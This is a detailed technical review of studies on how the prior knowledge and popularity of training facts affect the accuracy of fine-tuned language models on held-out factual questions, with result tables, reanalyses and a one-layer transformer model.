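If 26% of the completions gave the right birthplace for Marta Ilves, the invented sculptor, that fact would be at level 2. The levels don't correspond exactly to the SliCK categories, because greedy answers don't affect a fact's level. Level 1 probably contains many WeaklyKnown facts and some MaybeKnown ones.

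The wording of the openings also affects which level a fact is assigned to. One opening for the location of a place is "If you look where [E] is, you'll see", which could be followed by a description of the scenery as naturally as by the name of a county. A model could know a fact and still fail on several openings like this, so levels 2 and 3 may include some facts that the model knows well.

Each training set contained facts from a single level, spread evenly over ten topics about places, such as birthplaces, capitals and headquarters. The sets ranged from 60 examples to every available fact at that level. Training made one pass through the examples, compared with up to 50 for PaLM 2-S. The researchers tested each model on 9,555 held-out questions about the same ten topics and 11,613 questions about 14 others, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. They repeated each experiment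 with different random training sets and averaged the results.

### Results with 1,920 examples

The tables give the percentage of test questions that each Llama-3 model answered correctly after training on 1,920 examples. Bold type marks the best result in each column for each group of topics.

Llama-3-8B:

| Test topics | Training level | Test level 0 | Test level 1 | Test level 2 | Test level 3 | Test level 4 | Average |
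|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | **1.8** | 16.1 | 55.0 | 71.1 | 83.5 | 45.5 |
| Same | 1 | 1.0 | **40.1** | 63.9 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 52.7 |
| Same | 2 | 0.8 | 36.6 | **75.6** | 84.0 | 90.7 | **57.5** |
| Same | 3 | 0.6 | 27.2 | 70.3 | **85.9** | 91.7 | 55.2 |
| Same | 4 | 0.6 | 24.3 | 68.3 | 83.3 | **93.2** | 53.9 |
| New | 0 | **1.9** | 15.9 | 59.0 | 74.1 | 80.3 | 46.2 |
| New | 1 | 1.7 | 23.9 | 65.0 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
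| New | 2 | 1.5 | **25.0** | **70.5** | **83.7** | 87.9 | **53.7** |
| New | 3 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 63.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 | 51.0 |
| New | 4 | 0.9 | 17.7 | 63.6 | 80.6 | **88.4** | 50.3 |

Llama-3-70B:

| Test topics | Training level | Test level 0 | Test level 1 | Test level 2 | Test level 3 | Test level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | **3.7** | 22.7 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 72.1 | 40.8 |
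| Same | 1 | 1.9 | **43.9** | 63.5 | 66.2 | 79.5 | 51.0 |
| Same | 2 | 1.2 | 38.2 | **71.7** | 77.6 | 85.9 | **54.9** |
| Same | 3 | 1.0 | 31.5 | 68.3 | **81.1** | 88.5 | 54.1 |
| Same | 4 | 0.9 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 78.0 | **89.8** | 51.8 |
| New | 0 | **3.1** | 25.9 | 67.0 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 52.9 |
| New | 1 | 2.6 | 31.0 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 86.2 | 55.4 |
| New | 2 | 2.1 | **31.3** | **74.5** | 88.6 | 92.0 | **57.7** |
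| New | 3 | 1.9 | 26.7 | 69.6 | **89.6** | 91.2 | 55.8 |
| New | 4 | 0.8 | 21.8 | 66.5 | 84.9 | **92.3** | 53.3 |

Training on level 2 gave the highest average in all four comparisons, and training on level 0 gave the lowest. For the 8B model, level 2 led level 3 by 2.4 points on the same topics and 2.7 on new ones. For the 70B model, it led by 0.8 and 1.9 points. The 0.8-point lead is about as large as the variation between runs, so it could be chance.

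The results on new topics are the more important addition to the PaLM 2 work. A model trained on partly known facts about places also answered questions about founders and authors more accurately than a model trained on well-known facts about places.

As with PaLM 2, the tables have no row for the base model. The nearest reference point is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's general-purpose fine-tuned version, which averaged 53.8% on the same topics and 54.1% on the new ones. The model trained on level 2 facts therefore scored higher than Meta's version on questions about places, but not on the other topics.

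### What the averages leave out

The averages in the tables give each test level equal weight, although the levels differ greatly in size. For the 8B model, the questions on the same topics include 2,383 at level 0, 3,664 at level 1, 1,484 at level 2, 1,109 at level 3 and 915 at level 4. A level 4 question therefore counts about four times as much as a level 1 question.

Weighting the levels equally can be misleading. After training on level 2, the 70B model averaged 54.9% on the same topics and the 8B model 57.5%, even though both were tested on the same 9,555 questions and the 70B model got more of them right. The 70B model had mastered more of the questions beforehand, so more of them were in its higher levels, but the equally weighted average doesn't take that into account.

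Weighting each level by its actual number of questions, which the paper doesn't do, gives the share of all test questions that each model answered correctly:

| Training level | 8B, same topics | 8B, new topics | 70B, same topics | 70B, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.4 | 24.3 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| 1 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 48.7 | 42.4 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 50.8 | 43.7 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 41.2 |
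| 4 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 45.6 | 38.1 |

Level 2 still leads in every column, so its advantage doesn't depend on the equal weights, but the order of the other levels does. For the 8B model on the same topics, level 1 ranks fourth with equal weights and second with the real counts. For the 70B model on new topics, training on the best-known facts was slightly worse than training on facts the model had never got right.

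Much of the lead from training on level 2 comes from test questions at level 1. On the same topics and with the real counts, the 8B model trained on level 2 beat the one trained on level 3 by 4.1 points, and 3.6 of those points came from level 1 questions. In the PaLM 2 results, too, most of the lead came from facts that the model knew, but not reliably.

Neither weighting reflects what people ask in practice. EntityQuestions contains many obscure subjects, and models trained on the higher mastery levels would do relatively better on a test with more questions about famous ones.

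### Does training simply help facts of the same level?

Level 2 may have done well because training on each kind of fact mainly helps with facts of the same kind, not because partly known facts are better training data. In the tables, each training level gave the best result on its own test level in all ten columns for the same topics.

If so, level 2 could have the best equal-weight average because it is in the middle, even if its facts had no special value. Its distances from the five test levels add up to 6 (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2), compared with 7 for levels 1 and 3 and 10 for levels 0 and 4. If accuracy falls steadily as the training level gets further from the test level, the level with the smallest total has the best average.

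The matching may occur because facts at the same level share answers, so training on them improves the model's guesses. This could also explain the PaLM 2 results.

Fine-tuning can change a model's guesses. In one extreme case, Pletenev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten unknown facts, and it then answered "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times to all sorts of questions. In a version of the model trained on 500 unknown facts with one well-known fact added for each, 802 facts fell from HighlyKnown to Unknown, and in 23% of these cases the new wrong answer came from the unknown training facts.

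The new topics are a better test because their answers are mostly people and companies, so a habit of guessing certain places should help little. The matching is weaker there. On level 1 questions, the 8B model scored 15.9 points higher after training on level 1 than after training on level 4 when the topics were the same, and 6.2 points higher when they were new.

Training on level 2 also gave the best result in five of the ten columns for the new topics, compared with two of ten for the same topics. With the 8B model, it did better than training on level 1 for level 1 questions and better than training on level 3 for level 3 questions. Training on the same level as the questions still gave the best result in seven of the ten new-topic columns, though some of the margins were tiny.

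An earlier study by the same team found a sharper difference between training topics and new ones. In *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained four models separately on 60 examples from each mastery level, using 12 topics about places, and tested them on those topics and 12 others. On the training topics, models scored highest on a given level of test questions when trained on that same level in 17 of 20 comparisons (four models, five test levels). The paper reports a similar pattern on the new topics, but its tables show it in only 6 of 20 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 4.

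Matching therefore explains much of the pattern within topics, but it explains level 2's lead on new topics poorly, because the lead remains there even though the matching is weaker. This still doesn't show that partly known facts teach a model a better way to retrieve what it knows, since some matching remains on the new topics and could contribute to the lead. A stronger test would hold the answers constant, for example by training on level 2 and level 4 birthplace facts whose answers come from the same set of cities.

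### Smaller training sets and the nearest thing to a failed replication

Ye and colleagues report that the Llama-3 models did best with 240 examples, or 24 per topic. Training on more examples often made them worse, particularly when the examples were facts they didn't know. For the 8B model trained on level 0 facts, average accuracy on the same topics was 8.9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. The abstract gives a larger figure, up to 14%, but this seems to compare 1,920 level 0 examples with 240 level 2 examples, so it reflects differences in both the number of examples and the level of mastery.

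The choice of facts also mattered less with smaller training sets. The paper's figures imply that the 8B model trained on level 2 facts outscored the one trained on level 0 facts by about 4.8 points with 240 examples, compared with 12.1 points with 1,920.

This decline occurred even though the model hadn't learned most of the unknown facts. After one pass through 1,920 level 0 examples, the 8B model could answer only 16.6% of them, or about 320.

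The researchers note that the Llama-2 models did best with numbers of examples other than 240, and that the best number also depends on the training settings. Even for Llama-3-8B, in one set of the paper's results, the average for level 4 is higher with 1,920 examples (55.2%) than with 240 (54.0%).

In the same results, training on 240 examples from level 2 or level 3 gave nearly equal scores, at 59.3% and 59.1% on the same topics and 55.4% and 55.2% on new ones. Sorting the facts by level may also have little practical benefit. After training on a random mixture of levels, at whichever training-set size worked best, Llama-3-8B scored 58.7% on the same topics and 53.9% on new ones, compared with 58.8% and 54.0% for the best sorted set of 1,920 examples. In the PaLM 2 experiment, the natural mix also did about as well as the MaybeKnown set, as long as training stopped early.

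With only 60 training examples, level 2 is no longer generally the best level to train on. The table lists the best training level for each model in Ye and colleagues' earlier study, that level's equal-weight average, and the result for level 2.

| Model | Best level, same topics | Level 2, same topics | Best level, new topics | Level 2, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Level 1: 54.9 | 52.6 | Level 1: 49.4 | 43.8 |
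| Llama-2-13B | Level 3: 53.0 | 52.4 | Level 2: 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Level 3: 52.7 | 51.3 | Level 2: 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Level 3: 58.4 | 55.0 | Level 3: 52.4 | 49.8 |

Training on level 2 came out ahead in only two of the eight comparisons, both on new topics. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs, including level 3's 1.4-point lead over level 2 for Llama-3-8B. Others are too large to dismiss as run-to-run variation. On new topics, for example, Llama-2-7B scored 5.6 points higher after training on level 1 than after training on level 2, and each result had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

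This result comes closest to a failed replication of the advantage of partly known facts, but it counts only against a narrow version of the claim. Level 1, 2 or 3 gave the best result in every comparison across the four models, and all three levels consist of facts that the model completes correctly some of the time. Facts the model never got right, or nearly always got right, did not come first for any model.

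The earlier study also shows why researchers need to sort the facts separately for each model. 33 of the facts that Qwen-2-7B never completed correctly were at level 4 for Llama-3-8B. When the researchers trained three models on the same 60 examples, Llama-3-8B came within 1.4 points of its best result with sorted data, but Llama-2-7B fell 14.3 points short of its best and Qwen-2-7B fell 13.4 points short.

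### Drift from the base model

To find out why accuracy fell, Ye and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved Llama-3-8B's predictions from those of the base model. They looked at the first token of the answer and took the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model rated most likely. They then rescaled each model's probabilities for those ten tokens to add up to 1 and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

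KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the fine-tuned model's probability for token i and p′ᵢ is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical, and grows as they become more different. For example, if there are only two candidate tokens and fine-tuning changes their probabilities from 50:50 to 80:20, the divergence is 0.19 (using natural logarithms).

The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose again, most steeply for models trained on levels 0 and 1. Accuracy was lower when the divergence was higher. The researchers infer that too much training, especially on poorly known facts, pushes the model away from what it learned in pretraining.

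That fits the damage from training on level 0 facts, but it doesn't explain why training on level 2 beats training on level 4. The researchers measured the divergence only on level 4 test facts, where training on level 4 gave the best accuracy. The evidence is also a correlation, and a model that starts to miss questions it used to answer correctly will necessarily have different probabilities.

### Undoing part of the fine-tuning

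The researchers next ranked the 8B model's parameters by how much each had changed relative to its original value, then reset the most changed ones to their values in the base model. This raised accuracy for every training level. The table gives equal-weight averages on the same topics after training on 1,920 examples.

| Training level | Average in the main results | Before resetting | Best result after resetting | Share of parameters reset | Gain |
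|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.47 | 44.96 | 55.44 | 40% | 10.48 |
| 1 | 52.69 | 52.43 | 58.33 | 20% | 5.90 |
| 2 | 57.53 | 58.80 | 62.21 | 20% | 3.41 |
| 3 | 55.15 | 57.70 | 60.02 | 10% | 2.32 |
| 4 | 53.93 | 55.22 | 58.66 | 20% | 3.44 |

Resetting parameters recovered 10.48 points for the model trained on level 0 and cut the gap between it and the model trained on level 2 from 13.8 points to 6.8. So about half of the disadvantage of unknown facts came from changes that resetting could undo. However, the researchers tried resetting several shares of the parameters and picked the best results by test score, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be in practice.

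The model trained on level 0 kept most of the new facts it had learned when 20% of its parameters were reset. It answered 15.2% of its training questions, down from 16.6%, while its test average rose by almost 10 points. This doesn't prove that the lost facts were still present in the fine-tuned model, because the reset values came from the base model and could have restored the missing information.

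Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the parameter updates in fine-tuning are unnecessary, but that figure depends on how they measure an update. They divide each parameter's change by its original value, so a parameter that started near zero can rank among the most changed even if it changed very little. The most changed 1% of parameters account for about 70% of the total change by this measure, but they may account for far less of the absolute change.

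The method is also fragile. Resetting 40% of the parameters cut the average to 22.1% for the model trained on level 1 and 6.9% for the one trained on level 3, while the models trained on levels 0, 2 and 4 stayed above 55%. The paper suggests that models trained on less familiar facts can tolerate more resetting, but these results don't fit that explanation.

The averages before resetting also differ from the main results, by 2.6 points for level 3 on the same topics and 3.2 points for level 0 on new ones, although the models and training conditions are nominally the same. The paper doesn't explain this, but it is possibly because the resetting experiment used single runs. On new topics, level 2 leads level 3 by only 0.3 points here (54.0% against 53.8%), compared with 2.7 in the main results. Level 2 scores highest both times, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

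### Other studies that sort facts by prior knowledge

Few other studies compare partly known facts with well-known ones as training data. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) provides the closest support. It varied how well the training data agreed with a model's existing knowledge, and models got worse when the two agreed either too much or too little. The paper attributes this to changes in the model's internal knowledge during fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues draw a similar explanation from the KL divergence.

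Li and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the base models, a comparison missing from the PaLM 2 and Llama tables. After training on MaybeKnown facts, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 31.6% to 39.2% for LLaMA3-8B. Training on partly known facts can therefore improve on the base model as well as avoid the harm that other facts do. But the researchers didn't train on any other category alone, so their results don't show whether HighlyKnown facts would have worked as well.

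Despite the improvement, about 9% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown for Qwen2-7B fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown after training. None fell that far when the researchers sorted the facts twice without training in between. For LLaMA3-8B, about 1% of the HighlyKnown facts fell that far after training.

Li and colleagues then tried to extend the benefit with a second stage of training. They sorted the facts again after the first stage and trained on those that were now MaybeKnown, including some that had been WeaklyKnown or Unknown. They also mixed in a fifth of the facts that were now HighlyKnown to limit forgetting. The second stage added 0.8 points for Qwen2-7B and 0.4 for LLaMA3-8B, and further rounds on Qwen2-7B added nothing.

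In their LoRA experiments, Pletenev and colleagues tested whether adding HighlyKnown facts to a set of unknown ones limits the damage. They did not train on MaybeKnown facts. After training on 3,000 unknown facts alone, 22.2% of facts moved to a higher knowledge category and 23.5% to a lower one. With one HighlyKnown fact added for each unknown one, 22.9% moved up and 20.2% moved down.

Adding ten HighlyKnown facts for each unknown one reduced the falls further, to 14.9%, but the model then learned only 48% of the new facts instead of 98%. The training facts made up 14% of the test, so they could account for most of the rises. This is modest evidence that familiar facts protect a model's existing knowledge, but it does not show whether partly known facts would protect it better.

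The choice of facts may matter less for models that have already learned to answer questions than for base models, the only kind Ye and colleagues fine-tuned. *From Parameters to Prompts* compared known and unknown training facts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The gap in accuracy was consistently smaller in the instruction-tuned versions.

Kaplan and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out facts in the middle categories. When half of the training facts were Unknown, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points, to 43%, and its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell by about 13 points. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 18–19 points on MaybeKnown facts and 11–12 points on HighlyKnown ones.

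A model's recall of partly known facts is therefore easier both to damage and to improve. A small change in the model can determine whether the right answer or a competing one is most probable, which helps to explain why the choice of training data affects recall of these facts so strongly.

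## Fine-tuning on popular and on obscure entities

In the PaLM 2 and Llama experiments, researchers sorted training facts by how often the model got them right, but Ghosal and colleagues (2024) mostly sorted them by the popularity of the subject. They fine-tuned two older base models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found that facts about popular subjects made better training data than facts about obscure ones. They concluded that training on well-known facts is uniformly better than training on lesser-known ones. This seems to conflict with the PaLM 2 result, where training on partly known facts worked better than training on the best-known ones.

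### A simulation in which the model has seen every fact

Researchers can't easily control how often a fact appears in real pretraining text, so Ghosal and colleagues began with a small transformer and an invented language. Each pretraining example has one token each for the subject, relation and answer, as in "Ilves, born-in, Tartu". A fine-tuning example replaces the relation with a question token that never appears in pretraining, as in "Ilves, birthplace?, Tartu". The model has to learn to give the same answer after the question token as it did after the relation.

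All relations appear equally often in pretraining, but subjects follow a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most popular subject appears with probability proportional to 1/k^α. If α is 0, all subjects are equally common. If α is 1, the most popular subject appears 100 times as often as the 100th most popular, and if α is 2, 10,000 times as often.

After pretraining, the model could complete every fact in the original three-token format, including those about obscure subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned it on either the most popular or the least popular subjects in the fine-tuning data, and tested it on held-out facts in the question format. Accuracy was about 10 points higher after fine-tuning on the popular subjects.

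The two training sets differed in how often the model had seen their subjects, and so presumably in how firmly it had stored the facts. The truth of the answers and the question format were the same in both sets, so they can't explain this gap. Schulman's conjecture can't explain it either, because none of the training facts were new to the model.

The gap almost closed when the researchers made that exposure more equal by flattening the Zipf distribution, and it also shrank with more pretraining. They infer that facts the model has seen only a few times cause most of the effect. They expect the gap to persist in real language models because developers usually train on each text about once, so many facts appear only a few times.

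Unlike real text, the simulation's invented language has names that carry no clues to the answer, and its popular subjects are equally popular in every relation. The simulation therefore shows that unequal exposure is enough to produce a gap, but not how large the gap should be in a real model.

### Popular and obscure subjects with the same answers

Real questions about popular subjects may also differ from those about obscure subjects in their relations and answers. Ghosal and colleagues removed those differences in a test based on PopQA. They trained only on questions about three relations (country, sport and occupation), using only those with the most common answer for each relation. They then divided these questions into halves with more popular and less popular subjects. The table shows their examples, with the popularity figure for each subject.

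| Answer | From the popular half | From the obscure half |
|---|---|---|
| USA | In what country is Chrysler? (55,586) | In what country is Robinson? (142) |
| Soccer | What sport does Matty Blair play? (50,643) | What sport does Patrick Edema play? (46) |
| Actor | What is Vanessa Angel's occupation? (157,667) | What is Edwin Wallock's occupation? (68) |

The test questions covered the same three relations but had other answers. The results were:

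| Method | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting (no fine-tuning and no solved examples) | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the obscure half | 37.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the popular half | 44.5% |

Different relations or different training answers can't explain the 7.1-point gap between the two halves. The model learning from the popular half which answers are common can't explain it either, because a model that learned to answer "USA", "soccer" or "actor" would get every test question wrong. Neither the PaLM 2 results nor the Llama results on the same topics ruled out this last explanation.

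Both halves of the fine-tuning data reward a model for ignoring the subject, because "USA" is the right answer to every training question about countries. Accuracy on questions with other answers still rose above the zero-shot figure, by 17.3 points with the obscure half and 24.4 with the popular half. None of those answers appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the gains are good evidence that fine-tuning exposes knowledge the model already had.

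The size of the rise is harder to interpret because some of it probably comes from the model learning to answer briefly. Base models don't reliably answer bare questions, and the grading code looks for the right answer only in the first ten tokens of the output. A prompt with solved examples would have been a fairer baseline.

In this test, fine-tuning on even the obscure half nearly doubled the zero-shot score. The paper's statement that training on less well-known facts "actively harms" accuracy is therefore true here only in comparison with training on the popular half.

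Part of the 7.1-point gap between the halves could still come from unclear questions, if obscure subjects have ambiguous names more often. For example, several places are called Robinson, so a person couldn't answer "In what country is Robinson?" without more context. The paper also gives no margin of error for this test.

### Why popular training data helps with less popular questions

Ghosal and colleagues found that the model fine-tuned on the popular half and the model fine-tuned on the obscure half did about equally well on the most popular 20% of test questions. The popular-half model's lead grew as the researchers added less popular questions. This is nearly the reverse of what would happen if fine-tuning mainly helped with questions similar to the training questions, because then the popular-half model would have had its largest advantage on popular questions and the obscure-half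 model would have done better on obscure ones.

Each point on their graph gives the accuracy on all test questions above a certain popularity, which makes the lead on less popular questions look smaller than it is. If the lead is zero on the most popular 20% of questions and 7.1 points on the whole test, it must average about 8.9 points on the remaining 80%.

The lack of a gap on popular questions is weak evidence against matching, because a model may answer those questions correctly after almost any training, as PaLM 2-S did with HighlyKnown questions at early stopping. The result on less popular questions is much stronger evidence, because training on popular data gave higher accuracy there, while matching predicts lower accuracy. Still, a cumulative graph could hide a small advantage for the obscure half on the least popular questions.

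Ye and colleagues found that training on facts of one mastery level often worked best for test facts of the same level, especially within the same topics. The controlled PopQA test also keeps the topics the same, but its training and test questions share no answers, and this advantage disappears. This suggests that shared answers caused much of the advantage in the Llama experiments, though the comparison is indirect because popularity and mastery measure different things.

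Ghosal and colleagues think that fine-tuning on obscure facts reinforces a shortcut in which the model ignores the name in a question and gives a typical answer. The model can still recall firmly stored facts despite this shortcut, but it may fail to recall weakly stored ones. That would explain why the choice of training data mattered most for questions about less popular entities.

### Results on PopQA, EntityQuestions and MMLU

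The researchers also compared popular and obscure training data on all of PopQA, part of EntityQuestions, and the history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They ranked PopQA and EntityQuestions facts by the subject's Wikipedia page views. For MMLU they used the base model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The MMLU halves therefore differ in how much probability the base model gave the right answers, so they are closer to SliCK categories than to a split by popularity.

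They chose the learning rate, stopping point and other settings separately for each model and training set, so the gaps are unlikely to come from settings that suited one set better than another.

Fine-tuning on the popular half of the questions gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the obscure half, by about 6 points on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. Training on a random half was only slightly worse than training on the popular half and much better than training on the obscure half. Training on the full set was no better than training on the popular half.

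For MMLU history, Ghosal and colleagues give exact scores (in percent), with what appear to be margins of error of 0.2 to 0.5 points:

| Training set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most familiar questions | 61.4 | 68.7 |
| Least familiar questions | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| All questions | 58.8 | 67.4 |

Fine-tuning on the most familiar questions gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the least familiar, by 5.8 points for Llama and 9.3 for Mistral. According to the paper's text, the least familiar questions gave results 7–10% worse than either the most familiar questions or the full set, but this is true only of Mistral. For Llama, accuracy with the least familiar questions was 3.2 points lower than with the full set.

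Training on only the most familiar questions also beat training on all of them, by 2.6 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral. It isn't clear how large this top set was. The paper defines it as the better-known half of the questions, but the introduction reports a gain of up to 2.5% over the full set from training on the top 30%.

These comparisons don't hold the relations or answers constant, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the gaps on PopQA and EntityQuestions. Those differences probably don't explain most of the effect, since the gap was at least as large in the controlled test.

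As in the PaLM 2 experiment, fine-tuning only on poorly known facts gives clearly lower accuracy, but an ordinary mixture lowers it only slightly. Sorting a random sample of questions by how well known the facts are would add perhaps a point or two.

A small later test found a difference in the same direction. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on PopQA questions about capitals. The model scored 26.4% after training on places with many page views and 20.9% after training on places with few. They don't report matching the two sets by type of place, so the sets may have had different proportions of countries and counties.

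Xu and Chen also suggest that popular facts may be easier to recall partly because people write about them in more varied ways, not just more often. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on facts about film directors and varied how many ways the training text phrased each fact. After fine-tuning, the model was more accurate on held-out films when it had seen more phrasings.

### Popular facts with false answers

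All these experiments used true answers. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced true answers with plausible false ones, for example by changing the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. They fine-tuned four recent models on these changes and tested them on other facts connected to the altered ones through shared entities. They report that about 36% of the answers that had been right before training were wrong afterwards.

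Changing a popular fact generally damaged other facts more than changing an obscure one did, although the pattern was clear and consistent in only one of the four models. Popular facts were also more likely to be damaged when the researchers changed a different fact.

This is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' findings. A false answer about a popular subject conflicts with what the model has already stored, so training has to change the model more than it would for a true answer, which agrees with what is stored. The two papers also define popularity differently. Zhang and colleagues count how many facts share the same answer. By that measure, both halves of the controlled PopQA test would be equally popular, because they have the same three answers.

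The results suggest that popular facts are good training data only if the answers are correct. An error about a famous subject could do more harm than an error about an obscure one.

### How popular facts can win when HighlyKnown facts don't

The apparent conflict with the PaLM 2 results probably arises because the popular half is so broad. This is an inference, since Ghosal and colleagues didn't measure how well their models knew each PopQA or EntityQuestions fact.

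A model often doesn't know facts about popular subjects. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark that includes questions about academics, reports that GPT-4 answered only 16% correctly even for the most popular academics. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides Llama-3-8B's answers into correct ones and two types of error, then groups them by the subject's page views. One type of error made up 94% of the answers about the least popular subjects and still made up 34% for the most popular.

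The popular half therefore probably contains HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts and some Unknown ones, and the obscure half probably contains more Unknown facts. If so, comparing the halves is closer to comparing known facts with unknown ones than to comparing HighlyKnown facts with MaybeKnown ones.

This could be enough to produce the gap, as an example with invented proportions shows. Suppose 80% of the popular half and 48% of the obscure half are Known in the PaLM 2 sense (any category except Unknown). These average to the 64% that Gekhman and colleagues report for EntityQuestions as a whole. By their regression formula, a model that had fitted every training fact would score 41.1% if trained on the popular half and 36.1% if trained on the obscure half. If it had fitted all the Known facts and none of the Unknown ones, the scores would be 42.7% and 40.4%.

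The resulting gaps of 5.0 and 2.3 points are similar in size to those that Ghosal and colleagues found, although the formula comes from a different model. The formula also treats all Known facts as equally useful, so fine-tuning on the popular half can give higher accuracy whether HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts are the better training data.

*From Parameters to Prompts* used the same three benchmarks, so we can roughly compare sorting facts by popularity with sorting them by knowledge. It counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly with at least one prompt, so its known set also mixes fully and partly known facts. The table shows the better training set's lead in points. The two right-hand columns give results for base models at early stopping.

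| Benchmark | Popular minus obscure (Ghosal and colleagues) | Known minus unknown, Llama-3.1-8B | Known minus unknown, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | About 6 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| EntityQuestions | About 4 | 12.1 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | About 7 (sorted by loss) | 2.6 | 7.5 |

On EntityQuestions, sorting the fine-tuning facts by whether the model knew them made about three times as much difference to accuracy as sorting them by popularity. The exact ratio is unreliable because the studies used different model versions and samples of questions. Still, the large gap suggests that page views are a poor guide to which EntityQuestions facts a model knows, and that the popular half of the dataset is an especially mixed set of known and unknown facts.

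Guessing may also help reconcile the results, because SliCK can label a fact HighlyKnown if it is easy to guess. Robinson and Chrysler fall in different halves when sorted by popularity, but SliCK could put both in the same category if the model guesses "USA" by default.

If Ghosal and colleagues are right that some training facts teach a model to ignore the subject, easily guessed facts could do this too. The HighlyKnown set in the PaLM 2 experiment may have contained more easily guessed facts than the MaybeKnown set, which would explain part of MaybeKnown's lead. Researchers could test this by splitting the HighlyKnown facts into those about popular subjects and those about obscure ones, then fine-tuning on each group separately.

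### Studies that measure both popularity and knowledge

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on how popularity relates to knowledge, though it involves no fine-tuning. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it. An encoded fact counted as known only if the model also usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object.

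In the strongest models, popular facts were only a few percentage points more likely than long-tail facts to be encoded. The gap in recall was much larger, often more than 25 points. Popularity seems to affect how easily these models can produce a fact much more than whether they have stored it. Ghosal and colleagues built the same situation into their simulation, where the model had memorised every fact but had more trouble with obscure ones in a new format.

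This may be less true of the models that Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models encode more facts, so a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 has probably failed to store many of the obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues' test may also overstate how many facts a model encodes, since a passage of about 100 words can help the model guess what comes next.

Some studies separate a middle band of popularity, but they use it only to test models, not to train them. *Beyond Questions* (2026), for example, sorted entities into three bands by how many statements Wikidata has about them, and found that the effect of popularity differed among GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. This is another reason not to treat popularity as a fixed measure of what a model knows.

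No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on a middle band of popularity, or on facts sorted by both popularity and SliCK category. Such an experiment could show which explanation is right. Training on the most popular band should give the highest accuracy if the most firmly stored facts are always the best training data, but a middle band could do better if partly known facts are best and it contains more of them. The relations and answers would need to be the same across the bands, as in the controlled PopQA test.

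## A one-layer model of how fine-tuning can suppress stored facts

In the simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, the model had stored every fact, yet fine-tuning on obscure subjects still gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning on popular ones. To explain this, they analysed a one-layer transformer, which is simple enough for mathematical proofs. In this model, fine-tuning can leave a fact in the weights but reduce its influence on the answer. The theory also suggests why partly known facts might make the best training data, although they don't make that argument.

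### How the model combines two tokens

A transformer, the standard design for language models, uses attention to combine information from the tokens in its prompt. Attention gives each token a positive weight, with all the weights summing to 1, and adds up the tokens' information in proportion to those weights.

In the simplified model, a fine-tuning prompt has just two tokens, a subject s ("Ilves") and a question token q ("birthplace?"). The answer a ("Tartu") is also a single token. A vector φ(t), called an embedding, represents each token t. It has a 1 in the token's own position and 0 everywhere else, so the vectors of different tokens don't overlap. Training never changes these vectors. It changes only two matrices:

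- The value matrix W_V holds the facts. W_Vφ(s) is a list of scores, one for each possible next token, that depends only on the subject. W_Vφ(q) is the same kind of list for the question token.
- The key-query matrix W_KQ determines the attention weights.

If α is the attention on the subject, the final scores are:

α W_Vφ(s) + (1 − α) W_Vφ(q)

These scores are a weighted average of two lists, and a function called softmax turns the averages into probabilities. The list for "Ilves" may have high scores for "Tartu" and "sculptor", while the list for "birthplace?" has high scores for many cities. "Tartu" ranks first because it scores well on both.

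Ghosal and colleagues argue that this model can memorise any pretraining dataset in which each subject-relation pair has one answer. They construct a value matrix in which each subject and each relation adds 1 point to the score of each of its answers. Equal attention to the subject and relation halves these points, so the right answer scores 1 and the others score at most ½.

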